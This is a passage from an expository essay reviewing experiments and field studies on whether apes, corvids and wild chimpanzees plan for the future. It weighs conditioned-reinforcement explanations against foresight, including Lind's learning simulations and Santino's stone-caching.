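| Maria-Magdalena (chimpanzee) | 13 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 9 of 12 |
| Naong (orangutan) | 14 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 11 of 12 |

Linda chose the hose over the grape in eight trials but got it to the box in only four of them, so she was giving up a certain grape for an even chance of soup. A squirrel monkey in a preliminary version of this test needed repeated training and couldn't pass up the immediate reward.

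The results with unfamiliar tools are the most impressive. The lowest-scoring ape picked the working tool nine times in 12, and an ape choosing at random would do that well only about once in 2,500 sets of 12 trials. The apes didn't learn the answer during the experiment, since each ape's first five choices were all correct, 15 in total. When they chose a useless object, they never tried to drink with it.

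### The argument over the hose

Suddendorf, Corballis and Collier-Baker disputed all four experiments in 2009, and Osvath replied in 2010.

They argued that a single half-litre drink could have been enough for an ape to link the hose with soup. The ape might then take the hose expecting soup at once, put it down when none came, and remember where it was when the box arrived. Osvath answered that this link should fade, because soup never came soon after the ape chose the hose. He also thought it far simpler to suppose that the apes remembered what the hose was for.

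Osvath's first argument isn't convincing. Choosing the hose never brought soup at once, but *drinking* through it did, so every successful trial paired the hose with soup again. A thing paired with reward can become rewarding itself. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement, and researchers have since used computer simulations to see how much of the apes' behaviour it could explain. An ape could take the hose because it had come to like having one, without expecting soup now or later. Osvath accepts that the first experiment can't exclude this, and says the third was meant to.

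The dispute over the grape is easier to settle. Suddendorf and his colleagues complained that the apes hadn't chosen the hose significantly more often than the grape. Osvath replied that an animal without self-control would take the grape every time, so the number of hose choices should be compared with zero. The third experiment supports him. The apes took the grape in all 42 trials when they already had a hose, but passed it up in 28 of 42 when they didn't. They clearly valued a first hose, often more than their favourite fruit.

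The critics also wanted a control for the second experiment in which the apes would have no reason to expect soup. Osvath said it wasn't obvious why this would be more convincing than the third experiment, but it would be. If Linda had kept choosing the hose over grapes long after the box had stopped coming, that would suggest she just liked hoses, whereas if she had switched to the grape, her earlier choice of the hose would have depended on the coming soup. Bourjade and colleagues' later token test included a control of this kind.

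According to the critics, the apes in the third experiment took the first hose because they expected soup immediately, and then took the grape because one hose was enough. Osvath noticed that this explanation assumes the apes understood what the hose does. He conceded that the third experiment didn't show *when* they expected to use it, but said that the second did. It doesn't, because an ape that expected half a litre of soup straight away would also prefer the hose to a grape. The critics' explanation is still hard to believe, because the apes could see before every choice that the box wasn't there, and by the third experiment each had gone through 28 trials in which soup came more than an hour later.

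The apes may instead have learned to value *having* a hose, in which case a second one adds nothing and they choose the grape. This simpler explanation is harder to dismiss. A learner that stores a value for each action in each situation, as in Q-learning, could behave this way without representing the future. The third experiment therefore rules out only a crude kind of associative learning, in which each additional hose is as attractive as the first.

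The two sides nearly agreed on the fourth experiment. The critics accepted that the apes had learned what makes a tool work, and that the result was hard to explain unless they had some foresight. They still objected that the objects on the tray had prompted the apes. Osvath answered that all planning needs some sort of prompt, since otherwise plans would come to mind at random. He is right, because a shopper who sees candles and remembers that her brother's birthday is next week is still planning.

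But Osvath concludes that the apes probably imagined themselves drinking through the pipe. The results don't require this, since an ape could know that long hollow things work as straws, just as Panzee knew where her food was, without picturing any particular occasion. Osvath argues partly that because humans and apes are close relatives, the simplest explanation is that they use the same mental processes. Their kinship makes the conclusion more plausible, but three animals are a small basis for it.

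Corballis later changed his mind about animals in general, and Scientific American's *A New Frontier in Animal Intelligence* describes him as siding with researchers who credit animals with mental time travel. Suddendorf continued to stress that humans can simulate almost any event and judge how likely and desirable it is, whereas a food-storing bird shows such flexibility only with its food.

### Saving the hose on a full stomach

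None of this shows that an ape can prepare for a desire it doesn't currently have. Osvath tried to test that in a pilot study with Naong. Two keepers watched him drink rosehip soup from a bottle and agreed that his eagerness faded after about a litre. Osvath then offered him a litre three times a day, outside one of two connected enclosures. Naong could reach it only through a rubber hose that he had to find for himself, and he didn't know where the next serving would appear.

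On the first day Naong tore the hose to shreds before the soup came, and he got almost no soup by dipping sticks and cloths into it. The next day he found another hose and kept it for three days, taking it with him when he changed enclosures and when he went to sleep. Osvath recorded ten occasions when he carried it away after drinking. The soup had about 600 kilocalories a litre, so the experiment had to end for his health. When Osvath left a plastic string of the same length for him to find, Naong neither saved it nor tried to drink with it.

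This is some evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, because Naong had just drunk about as much soup as he seemed to want each time he saved the hose. But Naong is only one orangutan, and carrying a hose takes little effort. He may have kept it because he had come to prize it as a possession, a doubt that also applies to the earlier experiments.

### Is a working tool attractive even without a future?

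The psychologists Roberts and Feeney stated that doubt more precisely in 2009, suggesting that the apes might have taken the right tool because they remembered what it did, without expecting to use it later. People do this too. For example, someone may buy a good screwdriver at a flea market with no particular screw in mind.

They proposed a test. For several days, an ape would get soup at 12.10, which it needed a straw to drink, and honey at 13.20, which it needed a stick to reach. At 11.00 on the test day, it would have to choose between the straw and the stick. An ape that merely valued useful tools would have no reason to prefer the straw, but one that expected soup first would take it. Osvath and two colleagues replied that the ape might simply *know* that soup comes before honey, without imagining either. That is a fair objection if the question is whether apes have episodic foresight.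 For general planning, it hardly matters whether the ape imagines the soup or just knows it is coming first, as long as the prediction affects its choice. The ape's first choice would matter most, because after repeated tests it could learn a habit of taking the straw at 11.00.

Bräuer and Call (2015), in *Apes Produce Tools for Future Use*, addressed the doubt by giving apes no working tool that could attract them. They tested 14 chimpanzees, seven orangutans and four bonobos at Leipzig Zoo with a row of eight clear tubes. An ape could push a stick into a tube to knock a grape down within reach, but couldn't get the stick back, so it needed a new stick for each grape. The apes got two boards of soft wood that they could split into sticks, usually by biting.

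In each trial an ape had the boards for eight minutes while the tubes were closed. Then the tubes opened for 120 seconds, or 50 in later trials. In one condition every tube held a grape, and in another only one did. In a third, eight grapes lay on a table under the device, where the apes would soon be able to reach them by hand. An ape that just enjoyed making sticks, or liked to own them, should have made the same number in all three conditions.

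With both time limits, the apes made sticks in advance more often when the tubes held eight grapes than in either of the other conditions. They didn't try to use the sticks while the tubes were closed, but used them as soon as the tubes opened. Bräuer and Call found no differences between the three species, so the chimpanzees did as well as the others, unlike in Bourjade and colleagues' token test.

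However, the apes made fewer than two sticks per trial in advance when they could have used eight. With the 120-second limit, the number they made didn't differ significantly between eight grapes and one. Cutting the time to 50 seconds should have made preparation more important, but the apes didn't prepare more sticks. Bräuer and Call suggest the apes may have realised they needed a tool but been unable to anticipate how many.

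The apes also had a good reason not to prepare sticks in advance. They still had the boards when the tubes opened, and some could split off a new stick in five to ten seconds. In the 50 seconds available, apes didn't get significantly more grapes when they had prepared sticks than when they hadn't. Bräuer and Call count this in the apes' favour, because it suggests that the apes prepared for the task they expected even when earlier preparation hadn't got them more grapes.

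The experiment answers Roberts and Feeney only in part. A plain board isn't a working tool, so attraction to working tools can't explain why the apes split it. But the apes could see the grapes the whole time, and in training each ape had seen a grape in a tube, split a board and soon eaten the grape. The sight of a grape in a tube could have become a cue for splitting wood, and eight grapes could be a stronger cue than one. Bräuer and Call say that the presence of the grapes and the device can't explain the difference, since both were there in every condition, but the grapes were inside the tubes in only two of the conditions. An hour's delay with the device out of sight would have made a much stronger test.

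### How far ahead, and for what?

The apes' planning horizon in these studies was hours, far longer than a simple impatient learner could manage. With a discount factor of 0.999 per second, a reward 70 minutes away keeps about 1.5% of its value, so such a learner would give up a grape for the hose only if the fruit soup were worth at least about 67 grapes. After 14 hours, Dokana's and Kuno's fruit would have almost no value left. So the apes weren't passing reward back second by second at that rate.

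Holding the tool may have helped the apes get through the delay. An ape that holds a hose for an hour has a reminder in its hand, and if the hose has become valuable, the ape also has an immediate reason to keep it. The woman who phones the bakery has no such object. Naong's three days don't show planning much further ahead either, because he used his hose several times a day and never had to keep it for longer than a night before the next drink.

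The evidence that apes can plan in general is weaker. Between them, the apes showed a good deal of flexibility by selecting, keeping and making tools and recognising unfamiliar ones that would work. But the reward was always food or drink, and the apes already knew the device that held it. Even the hard pipe, a new tool, solved a problem they already knew. Dufour and Sterck's chimpanzees failed when they had to save something to trade instead.

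Schmied could say that soup in the next room is a nearby reward, the kind his imagined animal would be good at getting, though the reward is less clearly nearby when the ape keeps the tool overnight. He would find it harder to explain an ape that saved a hose for soup and also, without further training, put a blanket aside in the warm afternoon for a cold night.

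## Could simple learning explain the apes' successes?

Conditioned reinforcement could explain how an ape keeps a hose for hours without thinking of the soup. If a trainer repeatedly clicks just before feeding a rabbit, the rabbit will eventually work for the click alone. A tool could gain value in the same way during training, when the ape gets food soon after using it.

Learned value could explain how an animal succeeds after a long delay without solving the credit assignment problem that Schmied describes. The animal learns the tool's value in short training trials and remembers it for a very long time. When an experimenter holds out a tray, the ape takes the most attractive object on it, and may then keep the object because holding it feels good. An hour later, seeing the device prompts the ape to use the tool, so the ape never has to think about anything that isn't in front of it.

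Critics of the planning experiments had suggested for years that simple learning could explain the apes' successes. In *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018), Johan Lind simulated this kind of learning so that others could check how much of the animals' behaviour it explains.

### How a tool comes to beat a piece of fruit

Lind's simulated animal stores two kinds of value. One is v(S→B), the value of doing behaviour B when it perceives S, such as picking up a tool when it sees one. The other is w(S), the learned value of perceiving S at all. Suppose the animal perceives S, does B, and then perceives something new, S′. Both values change:

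Δv(S→B) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

The symbol Δ means "the change in". The term u(S′) is the inborn value of what comes next, which is high for food and zero for a tool, and w(S′) is its learned value. The learning rate, α, which Lind set to 0.2, is the share of the gap between the old value and the new experience that the animal closes each time. The w(S′) term is the conditioned reinforcement, which lets a behaviour gain value by leading to something merely associated with food.

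The equations resemble Q-learning but have no discount factor. The animal usually picks the option with the highest v. The chance of picking an option is proportional to e raised to the power βv, where β sets how strictly the animal follows its values. Lind set β to 1, so the animal is about 2.7 times as likely to pick an option as one worth one point less.

Suppose an ape is learning that a tool opens a device containing juice. As in Lind's simulations, the large reward (the juice) is worth 6, a small one (a piece of fruit) is worth 2, and taking the tool starts with a value of 1. On the first trial, the ape takes the tool and reaches the device, which has no learned value yet, so the value of taking the tool falls to 0.8. The ape then gets the juice, which raises the device's value by 0.2 × 6, to 1.2. On the second trial, taking the tool leads to something worth 1.2, so the value of taking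 it rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × (1.2 − 0.8), or 0.88.

| Training trials completed | Learned value of the device | Value of taking the tool | Chance of choosing the tool over the fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 27% |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.88 | 25% |
| 4 | 3.54 | 1.49 | 38% |
| 6 | 4.43 | 2.33 | 58% |
| 8 | 4.99 | 3.15 | 76% |
| 10 | 5.36 | 3.85 | 86% |

After six trials, the ape's stored value for the tool is higher than its stored value for the fruit, and it chooses the tool only by comparing the two. An observer might call this self-control, because the ape gives up food now for a tool that it can use only later.

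Without the w terms, taking the tool would never become worth as much as taking the small reward. Taking the tool leads only to a device, which has no inborn value, so after ten trials it would be worth about 0.11. Lind also simulated this simpler version, and his simulated animals increasingly took the small reward. An experiment that rules out this simpler kind of learning therefore doesn't rule out associative learning in general.

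### Ravens, stones and tokens

Lind simulated Mulcahy and Call's experiment with bonobos and orangutans, and a later one with ravens, which don't habitually use tools in the wild and have never been seen to barter there. *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) describes the raven experiment, which used five hand-raised birds, four in each condition. The ravens learned to open a box by dropping a stone into it, and to trade a bottle-cap token for food. They also had a chance to learn that some other objects were useless.

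In the basic test, a raven saw the baited box without having a stone, or met a person asking for the token without having one. An hour later, in a different place, it chose from a tray that held the useful object and three useless ones. The box or the trading partner came back after another 15 minutes, or after 17 hours in the overnight version. In two further tests, the tray also held a piece of food less attractive than the reward the raven could earn.

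| Delay after the choice | Food on the tray | Took the stone | Then used it | Took the token | Then traded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | no | 50 of 56 | 43 | 143 of 144 | 111 |
| 17 hours | no | 17 of 18 | 16 | 24 of 24 | 23 |
| 15 minutes | yes | 31 of 42 | 30 | 41 of 56 | 37 |
| none | yes | 42 of 42 | 42 | 56 of 56 | 56 |

The ravens did at least as well as apes with the tool, and much better than chimpanzees with the token. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens can plan in more than one domain. The psychologist Jonathan Redshaw at first told Scientific American that the result implied flexible planning may have evolved at least twice.

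Later that year, however, Redshaw published a critique with Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf. Taylor had already raised the main objection in National Geographic's *We Knew Ravens Are Smart. But Not This Smart* (2017), saying the ravens might just be choosing the object they most associated with food. The useful object was the only one on the tray that had ever earned them a large reward, so they could succeed without considering what would happen next. Robert Hampton, another psychologist, raised the same concern about apes and corvids, the family that includes ravens, crows and jays. He found it unsurprising that animals choose things that lead to reward, and thought it more interesting to ask whether they would obtain a tool only when it was going to be useful.

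Alice Auersperg, who studies animal cognition, argued in Gizmodo that the ravens can't be choosing a token merely because they associate it with food, since they turn down food to get it. Her argument would work against a version of Lind's model without w, the learned value of a stimulus. But in the full model, a token that has earned enough good food has a higher learned value than a mediocre snack.

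### What the simulations matched

Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each study, following its order of training and testing and using the same settings for every study. The simulated animals chose the useful object far more often than the useless ones. The simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes because they had more training and had already learned that the other objects were worthless. The real ravens had also done better than the real apes. The simulations also reproduced much of the rise and fall in success from one test to the next.

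The simulated ravens did worse than the real ones with the stone. Lind suggests that the real birds benefited from a lifetime of handling objects, which he left out of the simulation. With the token, the simulated birds had more self-control than the real ones. After 35 training trials, they almost never take the snack, whereas the real ravens took it in 15 of 56 trials. Kabadayi and Osvath hadn't measured how much the ravens preferred one food to the other, so Lind had to guess the reward values of 6 and 2.

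The simulation also didn't model how an animal keeps its tool during the delay. Lind assumed that the animals already knew how to hold objects and move between rooms, and a simulated animal can use its chosen object once the delay ends. Real apes often chose well and then lost or broke their tools, so keeping one for an hour isn't trivial. Learned value could explain why apes keep tools, since an ape may enjoy holding a valued object, but Lind didn't simulate this.

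Lind compared his model with a simpler learner but not with a simulated animal that plans, which might have matched the results just as well. He concludes only that nobody can rule out associative learning as a complete explanation of the two studies. Stockholm University announced his work under the title *Great apes and ravens plan without thinking*, which is a much stronger claim.

He also finds it strange that researchers doubt the power of associative learning in animals when programs that use it have beaten people at Go and chess. But the Go program he cites combined learned values with a tree search through possible future moves, so its victories don't show what learned values can do alone.

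### Answers from the other side

Kabadayi and Osvath argue that the ravens can't have learned their choices during the test, because all eight first choices were correct. The ravens later used the object in six of those eight trials. The model can easily explain the correct first choices. With Lind's settings and the eight practice trials he assumed for the stone, a simulated raven would choose the stone over three objects it knew to be useless about 85% of the time on its first try. After 35 practice trials with the token, it would choose the token about 99% of the time. All eight first choices would therefore be correct about half the time.

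The researchers also point out that the ravens took the useful object more often when they could use it immediately. They argue that the delay shouldn't matter if the ravens valued the object only for itself. But the simulated ravens showed the same pattern. They were rewarded for every choice without a delay, though only for every second choice with one, because they chose the object once without reward and again afterwards with reward. The real ravens also took the test without a delay last, when they had the most practice.

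The apes' success with unfamiliar tools is much harder to explain with the model. In the Osvaths' fourth experiment, the apes usually chose a new object that would work as a straw over a stick that had earned them honey. Lind's model gives every new object the same starting value, so it predicts that the apes would favour the stick. The model could fit their choices if value spread from the hose to similar things. But the new straws differed from the hose in size and shape, so the value would have to spread mainly to long, hollow objects. Those are exactly the features that make a straw work, so the apes seem to know something about straws.

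New Caledonian crows provide similar evidence that value doesn't attach equally easily to everything that comes before food. In *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types* (2011), Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues found that crows quickly learned which objects would raise the water in a tube and bring floating food within reach, but didn't learn to tell the objects apart when the link between object and reward was arbitrary. Conditioned reinforcement alone should produce learning in both cases. But Lind co-wrote a 2017 paper arguing that such experiments show trial and error without any understanding of causes.

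Defenders of planning also cite Mulcahy and Call's control, in which apes didn't need to use the tool and brought it back in only 2 of 16 trials. Lind's simulated apes brought it back more often. He replies that a larger penalty for carrying the tool would narrow the gap. But he had first given his simulated apes the usual training with the tool. If the real apes had never used it to get juice, as Osvath says, the model should also predict that they would leave it behind.

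Learned value also doesn't easily explain why Dufour and Sterck's chimpanzees failed to save tokens that had so often earned them food.

*An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use* (Mulcahy, 2018) also gives some support for foresight. It describes an orangutan who used a tool to rake in rewards and then hung it up, mostly when he could expect to use it again soon and rarely when he couldn't. If the tool had one fixed value for him, he should have treated it the same way each time. But the signs that more food was coming could have become a cue for hanging it up, and the evidence comes from only one animal.

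### When every tool has earned food

Taylor and Suddendorf later worked with researchers who took a more generous view of animal planning to design an experiment that would meet the criticism of the raven study, and they registered the method in advance. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, taught crows to get food with each of three tools: a stick in a tube, a stone in a box with a collapsing platform, and a hook in a food dispenser.

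The crows then learned a sequence of events using only the tube. They saw the baited tube for a minute, chose from a set of objects in another compartment five minutes later, and got access to the tube ten minutes after that. Four of the nine crows completed the training. In the test, these four saw either the platform box or the dispenser instead of the tube, then chose among the three tools, a ball, and a piece of apple.

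If the crows had chosen by a fixed learned value, they would have picked the stick, because it had earned them the most food in the earlier sequence. But one crow chose the right tool in nine of ten trials, two others in seven, and the fourth in only three. Random choice would have produced about two correct choices. The three successful crows also beat chance if we leave out the ball and the apple and count only the tools as options.

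Lind's model can't explain this as it stands, because in the model the stone's value doesn't depend on a device that is out of sight. The model would need to include a memory of the device and an association, learned in training, between stones and platforms. A crow could then pick the stone because the platform reminded it of stones, without expecting to meet the platform again. Boeckle and colleagues admit that they can't fully exclude some kind of associative learning.

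However, each such addition makes the learning less simple. A learner that remembers which device is next door and knows which tool works in it already has a small world model. The remaining question is whether it uses that model to predict what it will need.

### Do people plan this way too?

People do many useful things in advance because doing them has become habitual or attractive. A woman leaving home takes her keys without imagining the locked door. People also like having money, which has no inborn value, because they have exchanged it for other things all their lives. Many save it with no particular purchase in mind. An observer who saw only these behaviors could explain them with Lind's equations.

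Young children may pass the usual tests in this way. The University of St Andrews' *Are four-year-olds able to plan for the future?* describes an experiment in which children learned to work one vending machine with a triangular token and another with a square one. The researchers then took the triangle machine away and let each child choose a token. Most children aged five to seven took the square. Four-year-olds were as likely to take the triangle as the square, although Boeckle and colleagues note that they clearly remembered which problem they had seen.

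This result complicates comparisons between apes and children. Scarf, Smith and Stuart (2014), in *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down*, judged apes and preschool children by the same criteria and concluded that some great apes are capable of mental time travel. If four-year-olds can pass the ordinary test by choosing whatever has earned a reward, then matching them is weaker evidence of mental time travel than Scarf and his colleagues thought. The result also makes the apes' success a poor reason to think they differ from young children. Four-year-olds respond strongly to approval, as the marshmallow experiments showed, so an animal could fail the vending-machine test for reasons other than a weak desire for approval.

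Older people can do more than Lind's simulated animal, since they can order a birthday cake for the first time and plan around the bakery's closing day. But learned value may still be part of how they plan. Byrnes's account of the cake order differs from Lind's model mainly in attaching the value to a thought rather than to an object or situation that the animal perceives.

Schmied's view of people is even closer to Lind's view of ravens. He thinks most human planning consists of patterns people learned because they were rewarded with approval. If so, showing that an ape saves tools because of past reward wouldn't distinguish it from a person who saves for a pension because of past praise. To find a difference, experimenters would have to show that people adjust to a changed future when apes keep doing what was rewarded before.

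### How to make the explanations disagree

An animal that plans and one that relies on learned value will choose differently only when the most rewarded object isn't the one the animal will need. A test therefore has to offer the useful object alongside others that have earned just as much food, as in the test of children with two tokens.

The experimenter also has to make the tool useless after training. Boeckle and colleagues suggest removing or destroying the device in front of the animal before it chooses. An animal that looked ahead would stop taking the tool at once and accept the apple. But if long training had raised the value of taking the tool to 6, a simulated animal with Lind's settings would at first still choose it over a fruit worth 2 about 98% of the time. Each unrewarded choice would then cut the tool's value by a fifth, so the fruit would be worth more only after five such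 choices.

This difference shows up in the animal's first choice after the change, so experimenters should give that choice the most weight. If they need more trials, they can withhold the reward for a correct choice, as Lind recommends, so that the animal can't learn the answer during the test. They should also keep the device out of sight when the animal chooses, and use a person who has never given the animal food in a trade. Otherwise the animal may be reacting to a cue.

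*Time in mind* (2026) describes a test of eight western scrub-jays, birds that hide food. The jays learned that they would get breakfast in one room but not in another. During this time they had only powdered food, which they couldn't store, so they got no reward for hiding food in either room. Then, in a single unexpected trial one evening, they received whole food items. They hid about 16 in the room without breakfast and about five in the other.

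Lind says that his model doesn't cover animals that specialize in hiding food, partly because it doesn't include hunger. But a jay might tend to put food where it has been hungry, without picturing the next morning. The result may also not hold for other jays, since *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025) reports that Canada jays didn't show it.

Experimenters could test chimpanzees with a version of Roberts and Feeney's choice between a straw for soup and a stick for honey. Each chimpanzee would first get equal practice with both tools, for equally attractive rewards. One afternoon it would watch a keeper dismantle the honey box and carry the pieces away. An hour later, in another room, it would choose between the straw and the stick for the first time, and it would have to keep its choice overnight. About half of the chimpanzees should take the straw if they choose by learned value,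 and nearly all should if they choose by foresight.

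## Do chimpanzees plan when no experimenter has trained them?

In every tool-saving test, an experimenter first taught the apes that a tool brings food, and critics base their simpler explanation on this training. Chimpanzees also do some things without training that look like planning, but they have had years to learn these things by themselves, and usually nobody recorded how. The best-known example is Santino, a male chimpanzee at Furuvik Zoo who threw stones at visitors.

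### Stones gathered before opening time

Santino became the dominant male of his group at 16, and soon afterwards he began occasionally throwing stones across the moat around the chimpanzees' island. In early June 1997 he started throwing far more. Keepers searched the island and found five piles of three to eight stones each on the shore facing the public. Algae on the stones suggested that he had taken them from the moat.

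One keeper then hid in a room from which she could see about three-quarters of the island. The chimpanzees went out at about eight, and the zoo opened at ten. On five mornings in a row, she saw Santino pull stones out of the water and pile them on the shore. He threw them later each morning, once the first crowds had assembled. Staff then kept the chimpanzees indoors until opening time, and Santino gathered no stones, though he still displayed at the visitors. When staff let him out early again some weeks later, he gathered stones again, but less often, and he stopped in mid-July.

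In 1998 Santino also began making missiles out of concrete. Frost loosens the surface of the island's concrete rocks, and the loose patches sound hollow. Santino knocked gently on the concrete, sometimes hit it harder to break off a disc, and often carried the disc to his piles. Osvath, who reported the case in 2009, estimates from interviews with three senior keepers that over about a decade they saw Santino gather stones at least 50 times and make discs at least 18 times. Only the records from the five mornings in 1997 come from systematic observation. Keepers had to remove any pile they found, so nobody could routinely track a stone from when Santino took it out of the moat to when he threw it at the crowd.

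Osvath infers planning mainly from Santino's mood. The keepers said he was always calm when he gathered stones and always agitated when he threw them, typically several hours later. If they were right, he was preparing for a state he wasn't yet in, which animals can't do according to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. Unlike the apes in the tool-saving tests, he also wasn't trying to get food.

Osvath also points out that Santino made no piles when the zoo was closed for the season. The lack of piles in autumn is weak evidence of planning, because he lost interest in mid-July while the zoo stayed open through August. In spring he spent weeks outdoors without gathering anything and started only when the visitors came back. He may have been expecting more visitors, but seeing them could also have revived an old habit.

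The main objection, which the psychologist Sara Shettleworth, and Suddendorf and Corballis, raised in 2010, is that nobody recorded how Santino began piling up stones. *Stone-Throwing Chimp Thinks Ahead* (2012) describes sceptics who suggested that he was repeating learned responses. He might once have idly pulled some stones out of the water, left them on the shore, and happened to grab them during a display. The crowd's reaction would have rewarded the throw, and stones on that shore could then have become attractive through conditioned reinforcement. Osvath later replied that even if the behaviour started by chance, critics still have to explain the long delays and the disc-making. The simulations of apes and ravens showed that long delays are not much of a problem for an explanation based on learned value. The discs are harder to explain, because Santino had to work on the rock before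 he had anything to throw.

### Concrete under the hay

In 2010 Osvath returned to Furuvik with a colleague to record how the throwing started at the beginning of a season. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* (Osvath and Karvonen, 2012) covers a period when the only visitors were guided groups who knew about the throwing and had agreed to be there. The observers could therefore let Santino prepare without stepping in.

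On the first day Santino made three aggressive displays with pieces of concrete, and each time the guide moved the group back before he could throw. When the group returned 190 minutes later, he strolled towards them with two pieces in his hand, stopped to bite an apple he had found floating in the moat, and threw suddenly once he was in range.

The next day, two more displays failed in the same way. After the group had left, he fetched a melon-sized heap of hay from indoors, put it eight metres from the visitors' area, and placed some concrete under it. When the group came back an hour later, he was sitting beside the hay, and he threw a hidden piece without displaying first. He then threw two more from behind a log. After the group left, he put another two pieces under the hay, and he threw them when the group returned 20 minutes later.

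Over the season, the observers saw him hide missiles four times. They also collected 46 missiles he hadn't thrown, 35 of them from under hay, behind logs or behind a rock. He displayed before seven of his eight throws or attempted throws with visible missiles, but before none of the eight with hidden ones.

Osvath and Karvonen are almost certain that no earlier hay pile went unnoticed, because keepers had watched the island closely for years. They conclude that Santino was bringing about a new kind of event rather than preparing for a familiar one. They don't claim that he understood what visitors think, since he could have done this by knowing only what they can and can't see.

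Santino may have kept hiding missiles because his first hidden throw happened to work. Luck explains the first hiding less well, because although he sometimes carried hay outside to rest on, he took it to a sheltered spot by the door, well away from the visitors. But the argument that he invented the tactic depends on that one event.

It is also unclear whether the hay helped. The group had moved back when the chimpanzee displayed, and on the first day he got close by walking calmly with the concrete in his hand. That success could have taught him to stop displaying. At least six of the eight attempts with visible missiles came before he had hidden anything, so the difference in his displays between visible and hidden missiles may largely reflect a change over time. Some of the missiles behind the logs may have broken off there, although eight other places with loose concrete had no missiles.

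These observations are weaker evidence than the earlier ones that Santino acted for a future need. He hid missiles only when a group had just left, and he waited an hour at most for it to come back, so he may have wanted to throw something the whole time. The researchers couldn't repeat the study in 2011 because Santino injured his hip and threw nothing that year, even after he healed.

Santino can't have learned his methods from the females in his group, who showed little interest in them. His case can show that a chimpanzee is capable of something, but not that chimpanzees usually do it. He is also a poor example of planning without social reward, because he got a reaction from a crowd. The crowd's attention was hardly approval, but Schmied counts pleasure in others' attention as social reward.

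### Up early for figs

Byrnes and Schmied would make different predictions about an animal that knows of ripe figs a long walk away. Wild chimpanzees in the Taï forest in Côte d'Ivoire often have to decide when to set out for a distant fig tree. For *Wild chimpanzees plan their breakfast time, type, and location* (2014), Janmaat, Polansky and colleagues followed five adult females for a total of 275 days, in three periods when fruit was scarce. Monkeys, hornbills and squirrels compete for figs, so a chimpanzee that arrives late may find the tree bare. There is less hurry to reach other breakfast foods, such as *Panda* nuts, which only chimpanzees can open because it takes a tool.

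The females left their nests earlier when they were going to eat figs, but only if the figs were far away. They reached distant fig trees at about the same time of day as near ones, so the early start made up for the longer walk. On some of these early starts, they walked nervously along the forest floor in the dark. When they were going to eat other foods, they sometimes left as much as two hours later. Leaving late had advantages too, because leopards hunt on the forest floor in the early morning and all the females had young offspring.

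They also seemed to prepare the evening before. Chimpanzees build a new nest each night, and according to the Max Planck Society's *The early chimp gets the fig*, these females placed theirs more in the direction of the next morning's breakfast if the fruit there would soon be gone.

*What animals do not do or fail to find* (Janmaat, 2019) explains how the team dealt with simpler explanations. Females that got up late might have eaten other food only because they had missed the figs, but then they would have checked the empty fig trees first, and they never did. They also walked faster to figs than to other breakfasts. A nest might lie on the way to a fig tree because night fell before the female could reach the tree, so the team's statistical model accounted for how far she had travelled. The models also allowed for the weather, and Janmaat drew on 46 earlier field studies to decide what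 else might affect when a primate leaves its sleeping site.

Learning from repetition is harder to exclude. The females slept in a new place 98% of the time, and a fig tree was empty after an average of 1.9 feeding visits, so they had little chance to learn by trial and error when to leave a particular nest for a particular tree. But a female could have learned over many years, or from travelling with her mother, that distant figs require an early start. To apply that rule from a new nest, she would still need a world model to know how far away the tree was. If her prediction about the tree affects what time she gets up, she is planning in the sense used here, however she learned the rule.

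The females planned one night ahead when they chose where to nest, and as far ahead as the walk would take when they chose when to leave. The results fit Byrnes's prediction that the animal would set off in time, but do not support his stronger prediction that it would do so even if it had just eaten. The females were presumably hungry at dawn, and nobody tested how hungry they were when they chose where to sleep.

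Other work in the same forest shows that chimpanzees know a lot about food they can't see. Of the trees that five females inspected, 38% had no fruit on the branches or the ground. The females were more likely to check an empty tree if it belonged to a species whose trees tend to fruit together. Another study followed one female over three years and found that she was more likely to check trees where she had fed often, or found a lot of fruit, in earlier years. So chimpanzees act on general knowledge about the future, the middle of Suddendorf and Corballis's three grades of foresight.

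### Tools for a nest out of sight

Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of Congo, eat termites from two kinds of nest. At a mound, they can open a hole with a finger or a twig and then fish termites out with a plant stem, whose end they fray into a brush. At an underground nest, they first have to drive a strong stick into the soil. Musgrave, Koni and colleagues used video, mostly from cameras at the nests, to find out which tools the chimpanzees arrived with (*Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts*, 2023).

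| Tool | Times seen | Brought along | What the chimpanzees need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing stem | 239 | 190 | A fresh stem, nearly always from one or two kinds of herb |
| Puncturing stick | 42 | 8 | A hard branch, but old ones lie at the nest for weeks |
| Twig for opening a mound | 18 | 0 | Almost any twig |
| Club for breaking into a beehive | 14 | 6 | A club that suits the hive |
| Other honey tool | 10 | 0 | Optional |
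| Leaf sponge for drinking | 14 | 0 | Any leaves within reach |

The chimpanzees mostly carried the tool they would need and might not find on arrival. They took a puncturing stick to an underground nest seven times, always with a fishing stem, and never took one to a mound, where it would have been useless. Musgrave and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees set out for a particular kind of nest, and cite Byrne, Sanz and Morgan (2013) in support.

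However, a camera at the nest doesn't show where the journey began. A chimpanzee might have seen the nest, gone off to pick a stem and come back. This can't explain every case, since some chimpanzees came into view from places where the undergrowth hid the nest. At 21 of 37 nests, the nearest suitable herbs showed no sign that a chimpanzee had picked any, even though chimpanzees had recently fished at those nests.

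Musgrave and colleagues classify this as planning for a current need, the wish for termites. It is unknown how far ahead the chimpanzees planned, but it was probably often just the length of the walk to the nest. Chimpanzees in this forest have also kept termite tools while they rested, possibly to prepare for a later meal.

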